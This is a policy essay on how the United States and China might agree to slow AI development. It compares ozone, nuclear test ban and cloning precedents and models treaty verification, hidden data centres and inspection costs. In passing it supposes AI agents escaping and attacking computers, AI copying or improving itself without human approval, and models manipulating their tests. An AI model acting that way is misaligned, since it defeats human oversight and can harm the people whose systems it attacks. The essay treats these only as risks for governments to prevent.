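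In the Vienna Convention of 1985, countries agreed to study ozone depletion without accepting binding limits, which followed two years later. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for this, so he would impose limits at the start and only later set the conditions for lifting them. This makes sense if the danger is close, but it asks the less worried countries to stop before seeing evidence that might persuade them. Finke largely avoids this difficulty by assuming that governments willing to negotiate would already consider AI about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. Country B, with its estimate of 2 percent, would probably not join those negotiations.

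### Why AI is a harder case than ozone

Barrett himself calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty "unusually favourable". The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. A developer that delays an AI model lacks that advantage. Customers may accept a safer model that can do the same work, but the developer has no substitute to sell for work that only the delayed model could do.

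The costs differ even more. The EPA expected protecting the ozone layer to cost Americans $21 billion, and the real cost turned out lower. The cost of slowing AI is the value of everything that better models would have done in the meantime, and respectable economists' estimates of that value differ by a factor of ten. The benefits of protecting the ozone layer exceeded the costs on any plausible estimate, whereas a small change in the probability of catastrophe or in the expected gain from AI can reverse whether slowing it is worthwhile, as it does for country B.

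Governments negotiating limits on CFCs could also measure what they were bargaining over. Scientists tracked the ozone layer, and governments calculated each country's CFC consumption in tonnes as production plus imports minus exports, a figure others could check. AI has no accepted measure of capability, let alone danger. This makes it harder to pay countries for results, because both sides must agree on whether there were any.

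The biggest difference is that a lead in AI may give a country power over its rivals, which a lead in refrigerants never did. In an illustration by Gan, each country values strategic control at 4 and everything else it would lose in a catastrophe at 1. If both race, each expects half the control and faces a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. After development costs, the race is worth 1.0 to each. An agreement that cuts the risk to 10 percent and leaves control evenly divided is worth 2.5 to each.

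If the agreement instead gave A all the control, it would be worth only 0.7 to B by the same formula, so B would rather race, even at four times the risk. Gan chose these values without evidence, but they help explain why Salib expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

In theory, A could still compensate B, because full control under the agreement would be worth 4.3 to A. But B would give up its chance of control at the start and receive the compensation over many years. Once A was dominant, B could not make it continue. Access to American models would be an especially unreliable form of compensation, since Washington showed in June that it can cut off foreign customers overnight. B could ask for all the compensation in advance, but then A could not make B keep to the agreement.

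A can reduce the payment B needs by also slowing down. In the second section's example, B's gain drops from 8 to 3 if A credibly commits to waiting. Even if B still puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent, it then needs a payment of only 1 to stop, compared with 6 while A races.

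## Reciprocal limits between rivals

Under a reciprocal limit, a cautious country may not need to pay its rival to slow down. Each country slows down only while the other does, and speeds up again if the other cheats.

The two countries can accept the same limit for different reasons. Country A fears accidents, while B, as in the earlier examples, gains 3 from better medicine and schools and another 5 from not falling behind A. Suppose B also values the chance to overtake A at 3 if A slows down alone, and an accident in either country would harm both. The table compares B's outcome in each case with its outcome when both countries slow down.

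| What happens | If B puts the risk at 5% | If B puts the risk at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| B races, A slows | +1 | +4 |
| Both slow | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −7 | −1 |
| A races, B slows | −10 | −7 |

If both countries race and B puts the risk at 5 percent, B gains 3 but expects to lose 5 from its own possible accidents and 5 from A's, for a net of −7. If B puts the risk at 2 percent, the net is −1. B would most like A to slow down alone, but if A restarts as soon as it catches B racing, B does better by keeping the agreement at either risk estimate. In the previous section, B still wanted a payment at 2 percent because A had promised to wait whatever B did. B would prefer that both countries race only if it put the risk below 1.5 percent.

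A's threat to restart has to be credible. If B cheats and A stands still, A loses 5 from B's possible accidents, plus whatever it loses by being overtaken. If A races too, it gains 3 and loses 10, a net loss of 7. A therefore restarts only if it would lose more than 2 by being overtaken. It also has to discover the cheating early, because a restart recovers little once B is far ahead.

### The test ban of 1963

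The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to a reciprocal limit on nuclear tests in 1963, after almost a decade of public alarm. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout reached nearby islanders and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and children's teeth. Because fallout crossed borders, it also worried people in countries without nuclear weapons.

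The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, giving as one reason the tests by France, an American ally that had never joined the pause. It had prepared dozens of explosions, including the largest in history. The United States was less ready and did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

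Negotiations for a complete ban failed over inspections. Instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year. The Soviet Union, which suspected the inspectors would be spies, offered at most three.

The negotiators therefore left out underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such explosions from outside the other's territory, for example with aircraft that collected radioactive dust, so the treaty did not need inspectors. A member can leave on three months' notice. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after the Kennedy administration promised to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet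 Union did.

The treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race. Both superpowers moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing. A cap on the computing power used for training could similarly lead AI developers to put more effort into better algorithms and data.

France and China refused to join. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. France tested above its Pacific islands until 1974, when it moved underground after Australia and New Zealand sued it at the International Court of Justice. Their tests produced some fallout for 17 years, but radiation from tests still fell sharply because the two largest testers had stopped testing in the atmosphere. Washington and Moscow did not resume atmospheric tests in response, since the French and Chinese arsenals were much smaller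 than theirs.

Holdouts could do more damage to an AI agreement than to a nuclear one, because a holdout could build the superintelligence the agreement was meant to prevent, while a new nuclear power adds to a danger that already exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, estimates that if the United States and China stopped but could not restrain anyone else, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

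### What the draft AI treaties would limit

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, limits training by counting the arithmetic operations it uses. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, but inspectors can estimate how much computing it will take. The draft has three main thresholds:

- **Above 10^24 operations**, training is banned. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, used about three times as much.
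- **Between 10^22 and 10^24**, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Below 10^22**, a developer needs no approval.

Further training of existing models could use at most 10^23 operations, a limit meant to stop developers from substantially improving models whose weights are already public. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

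A fixed threshold becomes weaker as algorithms improve. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could do it without approval. MIRI would therefore also ban research that makes AI more capable or easier to train, and would interview researchers to check that they were complying. These measures are much more intrusive than the test ban, which left physicists free to design better bombs.

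The United States and China would initially form the treaty's executive council, each with a veto. They would also run independent checks and receive all the information the treaty's technical staff collected, so neither would have to rely on the other's word or on an international agency's.

MIRI's draft would require a country to open a suspicious site within 24 hours of the council's request, but the request needs consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention's executive council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters majority. If sanctions fail, the draft permits sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so each might doubt that the other would bomb its data centres.

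The AI Futures Project proposes a later and shorter halt. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Both countries declare their computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only in audited clusters and open their research to scrutiny.

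Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without worrying that the other is cutting corners. A country like B would give up much less under Plan A than under MIRI's proposal, because AI would already have transformed the economy before the pause. In a podcast about the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox say that only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that the group was "not exactly de-growthers". But the plan allows models to become much more dangerous before the pause, so a secret violation during it could matter more.

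### Whether anyone could check

Research on verification partly supports the claim by David Sacks, Trump's adviser, that nobody could check China's promises. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the methods they examined still needed years of development. But they thought countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because inspectors inside data centres can often substitute for the missing technology.

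Their proposals begin with locating the chips. Inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Each data centre then keeps a record of what its chips did, to show that it is not secretly training a large model. Inspectors check part of the record by repeating some of the work. The data centre passes if its chips had too few unexplained hours for a forbidden training run.

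Repeating the work requires a computer that both countries trust not to steal secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. A simpler method is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while those answering users' questions need to send out little more than text. The limit could block large training runs and leave existing services working, without inspectors seeing any code.

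Undeclared chips are harder to deal with. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape outside notice. One with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In the satellite study the paper relies on, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

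What a hidden data centre could do depends on the treaty's threshold. The four draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten found with a number differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI would ban training above 10^24 operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10^25, and both Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues above 10^27. MIRI calculates that 16 H100 chips can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. Scaled up, this gives the shortest time in which a hidden data centre could reach each limit:

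| Limit in operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 11 days | 1 day | 3 hours |
| 10^25 | 16 weeks | 11 days | 1 day |
| 10^27 | 31 years | 3 years | 16 weeks |

Real training would take longer, because chips rarely work at full efficiency. Even so, a country could break the lowest limit within weeks in a building that satellites would probably miss. To break the highest limit within a year, it would have to hide tens of thousands of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a country that tried hard might hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

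The highest limit is thus most like the partial test ban, since each side could detect most violations from outside. But it would allow training runs more than 300 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's. Lower limits would stop more of the dangerous work but need inspectors, and the talks on a complete test ban broke down over inspections.

Tracking chip sales helps because each year of untracked sales adds to the stock that a country could hide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

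Sacks is right that Washington could not verify a strict limit from a distance today. Whether it could do so with inspectors depends on how much access Beijing would give and whether American companies would open their own data centres in return. The optimistic studies assume that governments badly want an agreement. Scher and Thiergart worked for MIRI, which supports a halt. Such studies can also easily underrate the risks of inspections. Gan cites arms control research suggesting that agreements are rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country, for instance by showing a rival what to attack.

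### How long an agreement can hold

Gan models how much inspection an agreement needs and when it stops being worthwhile. The benefit of a joint pause comes mainly from its length. The chance of catastrophe is 27 percent if both countries pause for 12 months, only slightly lower than the 29 percent if the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can safely last longer, and a 24-month one lowers the chance to 7 percent. If the slower country carries on after the first one finishes, however, the chance rises to 79 percent.

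Each country then has to decide whether to cheat. The payoffs are those from Gan's illustration in the previous section. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, before the cost of inspections, and 1.0 if both race openly. A country that races secretly and isn't caught in time gets 3.2, while the one that waited gets 0.6. If the cheater is caught in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the open race.

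Let p be the chance of catching a cheater in time. Cheating does not pay if

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which means that p must be at least 32 percent. Inspectors do not have to be nearly certain of catching a violation, because a country that is caught loses so much. A government that can't tolerate a 68 percent chance of missing a violation would need more inspections than the model requires.

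Gan calls the time available for catching a cheater the response window. If the window is w months, inspectors need a detection rate of about 0.383/w per month to deter cheating. Gan assumes that inspections cost each country 27 times this rate. Each country gains 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing, so the agreement can hold only if these inspections cost each country no more than 1.5.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, even if neither cheats. The later a secret programme starts, the more computing power it has and the less time it needs to reach the leader's frozen level.

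| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough inspections | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost exceeds the gain after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement holds for at least 31.8 months, the last point the example covers. After that point, a cheater could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended and development restarted. If inspections cost twice as much, the agreement never starts.

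A slow response also shortens the agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart after catching a cheater, cooperation lasts 10.9 months instead of 18.9. The Kennedy administration's promise to stay ready for new nuclear tests was meant to avoid this kind of delay. The agreement also lasts only 10.9 months if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production, which could slow that growth.

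Inspections have to be better when the rivals are closely matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's standard cost no agreement is possible. Chip controls could therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, though they also make China less inclined to sign one. The model also suggests that waiting is risky if China's chip industry is catching up.

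Like Gan's other results, these dates are illustrations, not forecasts. They also depend on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of AI first after its planned restart. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

A greater danger of catastrophe can also make cooperation harder. When Gan raises the risk of catastrophe in a race from the illustration's 40 percent to the main scenario's 80 percent, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating. Its threat to restart is then not credible, and better inspections cannot help. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.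 A government that is very afraid of AI may be a poor enforcer unless it can respond in another way, such as with sanctions.

### How an agreement should end

Countries with different fears can enter the same agreement and then disagree about when to leave it. If country A joined to prevent accidents and country B joined to avoid falling behind, better safety research might satisfy A while B still wanted the limit. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that listed conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Most set a fixed term or let members withdraw.

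Finke recommends a five-year limit on training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member threatened by extraordinary events could leave earlier, on four months' notice. He chose four months because companies have built a frontier data centre in that time, so members would need to react as quickly if an outsider began to catch up.

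The notice a country must give before leaving a treaty has to suit the technology. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, which made sense for battleships that took years to build. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 after six months' notice. Either period would be very long in AI, where a lead may last only about six months.

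A withdrawal clause is also too slow a response to cheating. If the leader in Gan's example had to wait four months before restarting, the agreement would hold for less than four months. A treaty would need a separate rule that let a country resume as soon as inspectors confirmed a violation. Finke's five-year term and the five-year pause in Plan A are much longer than Gan's 18.9 months. To last that long, they would need cheaper inspections, slower chip growth or regular renegotiation.

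### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It was a political statement without inspections or penalties, and it concerned one use of AI rather than how capable the technology may become. Both countries could accept it easily because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

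The talks broadened after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a name that could cover almost anything to do with AI, not just the superintelligence that worries supporters of pacing.

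The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached an unwritten understanding on military AI. Without an agreed text, either government can later describe the understanding differently, and an inspector would have nothing to check. None of these meetings produced a limit on the pace of AI development.

The incident channel could still help with a later agreement. If one country's AI agents escaped and attacked the other's computers, officials could use it to explain what had happened before the victim mistook it for a deliberate attack. But each government decides what to report through the channel, so it cannot replace inspections. Washington and Moscow agreed on an emergency line in June 1963, six weeks before they signed the test ban and almost five years after they began negotiating over nuclear tests.

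## A short list of shared prohibitions, with the rest left to each country

Washington and Beijing have found it easiest to agree on things neither wanted to do, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Governments could extend that approach by banning a few acts that almost all of them reject and keeping their own rules for everything else. Countries with different risk tolerances can agree on such a list because they would all reject the most extreme risks. For example, a country that accepts a 3 percent chance of catastrophe and one that accepts 8 percent would both refuse an experiment with a 50 percent chance.

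Governments have already tried to set shared prohibitions on the use of human embryos, which some people regard as persons and others as a few cells. They failed to agree on a treaty against cloning, but no country permits gene-edited babies.

### American limits on stem cell research

Embryonic stem cells can grow into any tissue in the body, and scientists usually obtain them by destroying an embryo a few days old. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. The research remained legal, and states and private donors could still pay for it. Britain, Israel and Singapore were more permissive, while Germany, France and Italy were stricter. The American limits lasted until March 2009.

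*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the policy's effect by comparing later papers that cited the field's early discoveries with papers that cited early work on RNA interference. That genetic technique emerged at about the same time, and the policy did not affect it. American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered, thanks to elite universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners.

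Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted all 1,847 papers in the field up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect. The two results are compatible because scientists published only 42 papers in the first five years after the main discovery of 1998, so an early shortfall hardly shows in the total.

The table gives each group's percentage of the world's papers. International papers count for every country involved.

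| Where the scientists worked | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34 | 29 | 34 |
| Permissive countries | 54 | 43 | 37 |
| Strict countries | 11 | 28 | 25 |

Scientists in strict countries did much less of this research than expected from their record in similar fields, and those in permissive countries did more. Within the United States, research became concentrated in states that paid for it, especially California. American scientists also chose partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as partners in strict ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Some researchers in China, India and Brazil saw American reluctance as a chance to get ahead.

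A similar limit on public money would do even less to slow AI, because private companies pay for most frontier models.

### A cloning treaty that asked for too much

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning, which is the creation of a baby with the genes of an existing person. The proposal did not cover research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo for its cells and never implant it. Both countries banned research cloning at home. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* explains that they knew other governments would not ban it, and they wanted to secure the easier ban first.

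The United States, Costa Rica and the Vatican, among others, wanted to ban both reproductive and research cloning. By autumn 2002 about 40 countries supported the wider ban, enough to prevent a consensus. Germany's parliament then told its diplomats to change their position, because a treaty banning only reproductive cloning seemed to amount to indirect approval of research cloning. Belgium and others responded by proposing a text that would explicitly allow research cloning. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter, which in practice ended the attempt to write a treaty.

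On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The Assembly asked governments to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. South Africa's delegate called the wording deliberately ambiguous. According to the United Nations record, Britain, China, India and France voted against the declaration but said they opposed reproductive cloning. Singapore's delegate said there was still "unanimity" on that point.

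The majority also included only four of the 16 countries that published the most embryonic stem cell research. Eleven of the others voted against the declaration, and Israel abstained. A UN vote for slower AI could have the same weakness, since governments without a frontier developer could easily outnumber those with one.

Supporters of a total ban had reason to reject the smaller one, because a treaty that mentioned only babies might have made research cloning look acceptable and reduced the pressure to ban it later. People who want to halt work on superintelligence may feel the same way about a short list of AI prohibitions. But with cloning, rejecting the smaller ban led to neither ban. A treaty could partly address this concern by stating that it takes no position on anything it leaves out.

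### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. Any children the girls have could inherit the change.

No worldwide treaty forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited human embryo, but scientists had already adopted a rule against it. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) describes a 2015 summit whose organisers included members of the American, British and Chinese scientific academies. The organisers said nobody should start such a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was a consensus in favour. They supported laboratory research on embryos, with suitable oversight. Their rule resembles a pacing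 regime for a single use of a technology.

Scientists in China and abroad condemned He, and several prominent ones called for a moratorium. Chinese investigators found that he had forged ethics papers and sent other people to take blood tests in place of his HIV-positive participants, according to *Making sense of it all*, an analysis of the case. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, *Human genome editing* reports. The judges convicted him of practising medicine without a licence, an offence that did not mention gene editing. China has since changed its criminal law to prohibit implanting edited embryos.

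Other governments mostly agree. The Center for Genetics and Society reported in 2020 that 75 of the 106 countries it surveyed prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none permitted it. Governments still have different rules for editing embryos in the laboratory. Zou and colleagues cite a count in which 11 countries allowed it and 19 prohibited it.

This agreement prevents the kind of leakage that happened with stem cells. A German stem cell scientist could move to Britain, but no country openly permits the creation of gene-edited babies. Scientists also depend on journals, funders, hospitals and colleagues, all of whom can turn them away. These pressures did not stop He Jiankui, who hid his work, but they made it hard for him to continue once people knew.

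The rule is now under strain. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes experiments with base editing, a more precise technique that changes single letters of DNA. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports on start-ups interested in using such methods in pregnancies. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that one such start-up, Origin Genomics, hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Companies with private investors depend less on grants and journals than university scientists do. Because the 2015 organisers did not say who would decide when their conditions had been met, a company and its critics can both claim to respect those conditions.

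### Red lines for AI

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two research organisations launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and so has the Chinese developer Z.ai. By early December, Washington and Beijing had announced nothing close to such an agreement.

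The call gives examples but does not endorse a particular list, which makes it easier to sign. It also cites the 2005 cloning declaration as a successful precedent. But governments opposed reproductive cloning before that vote, and the declaration mainly recorded their disagreement about research. Heritable editing is a better precedent because countries reached almost the same prohibition without first settling their other disagreements.

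Chinese and Western scientists have been more specific at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings held since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that included bans on AI that improves or copies itself and on using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024). The latest meeting, in London, focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that, within a year, people with little technical skill will gain some of the hacking abilities of states. Governments can oppose the spread of these abilities without limiting their own use of them.

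A red line is more useful if other countries can see when somebody crosses it and if both leading governments already fear what lies beyond it. Three of the proposals compare as follows:

| Proposed red line | Can outsiders see a violation? | Have both governments named the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| AI that copies or improves itself without human approval | Sometimes if it escapes; otherwise only with inspectors | Yes, but China more clearly in recent years |
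| Uncontrolled release of AI that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Usually, but perhaps too late | Yes |
| Offering AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons | Yes, by testing the model | Yes |

The United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which MIRI lists among encouraging signs from China. The declaration mentions problems of control as well as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Since then, Xi Jinping has spoken publicly about preventing loss of control, while the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan puts more emphasis on cyberattacks and weapons.

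A ban on releasing dangerous models would be the easiest for the two governments to check, because each can test what the other's companies offer. For open-weight models, however, the test may come too late. Testing whether a model could help make biological weapons is also difficult, because governments cannot exchange detailed questions and answers without spreading the knowledge they want to contain.

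### Thresholds that trigger a pause

A red line can also be a threshold at which a developer must pause until adequate safeguards exist. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two countries should negotiate when to brake instead of how fast to go. She proposes that they agree on early warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or unusual increases in computing power.

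Governments that disagree about the danger can accept the same threshold for pausing. Country D, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent, would lose 4 by slowing down now. But if D thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that any model will ever cross the threshold, its expected loss from promising to pause is only 0.2. A more worried country gets a promise from D that it expects to need. This could suit Chinese policymakers who think loss of control is unlikely, provided they would still keep the promise if a model crossed the threshold.

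Different risk tolerances are harder to reconcile. Suppose the danger from the newest models doubles every three months. It then takes a little over four months to rise from A's limit of 3 percent to B's limit of 8 percent, so a shared threshold of 8 percent gives A most of the protection it wants. If the danger doubles only once a year, A spends 17 months exposed to more risk than it would have accepted. B might accept a lower threshold if A also had to stop there, because B would worry less about falling behind.

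At the 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, but each company sets its own. Governments would need to agree on one definition and one set of tests, or the same model could require a pause in one country but not in another. They would also have to make sure someone runs the tests, because a developer that never tests for a dangerous ability can truthfully say it has not found one.

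Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* expects red lines only after a gradual process of building confidence. Wagman thinks trust is unnecessary if cheating is easy enough to detect and the consequences for the cheater are serious enough. She is probably right about models that companies release. But her first warning sign would appear inside companies' laboratories, and neither government can yet check the laboratories in the other country.

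### Whether a short list slows AI

A prohibition affects the pace of AI only if it forbids a capability that developers are already working toward or need along the way. Bans on cloning babies did not slow stem cell research, because the research did not require it. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions interferes just as little with developers' work.

To limit help with biological weapons, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data or block certain answers, which may delay a release but need not delay the next model. Hacking is harder to restrict without weakening useful skills, because a model that is good at repairing software also tends to be good at finding weaknesses in it. Developers also cannot monitor how people use open-weight models, so a strict prohibition on help with hacking could in effect ban the most capable of them.

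Such a ban would fall hardest on Chinese developers, which publish most of the leading open-weight models, and Beijing might see it as another American attempt to hold China back. The ban might even cover GLM-5.3, a model that built attacks on Firefox, though its developer, Z.ai, signed the call for red lines.

A ban on AI self-improvement could slow ordinary AI development, since companies increasingly use AI to build its successors. The effect would depend on the wording. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests prohibiting AI that significantly improves itself "without explicit human authorization". If a manager can authorise a whole research programme with one signature, the rule won't slow development. But if AI could run 100 experiments a day and people had to review each one, a team able to review only ten would cut the pace of experiments by 90 percent.

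Governments would find the first version much easier to accept. They could start with it and tighten the rule as evidence accumulated, if the agreement gave them a way to do so. The ozone treaty let its members strengthen existing limits without negotiating a new treaty, which helped them move from halving CFCs to eliminating them.
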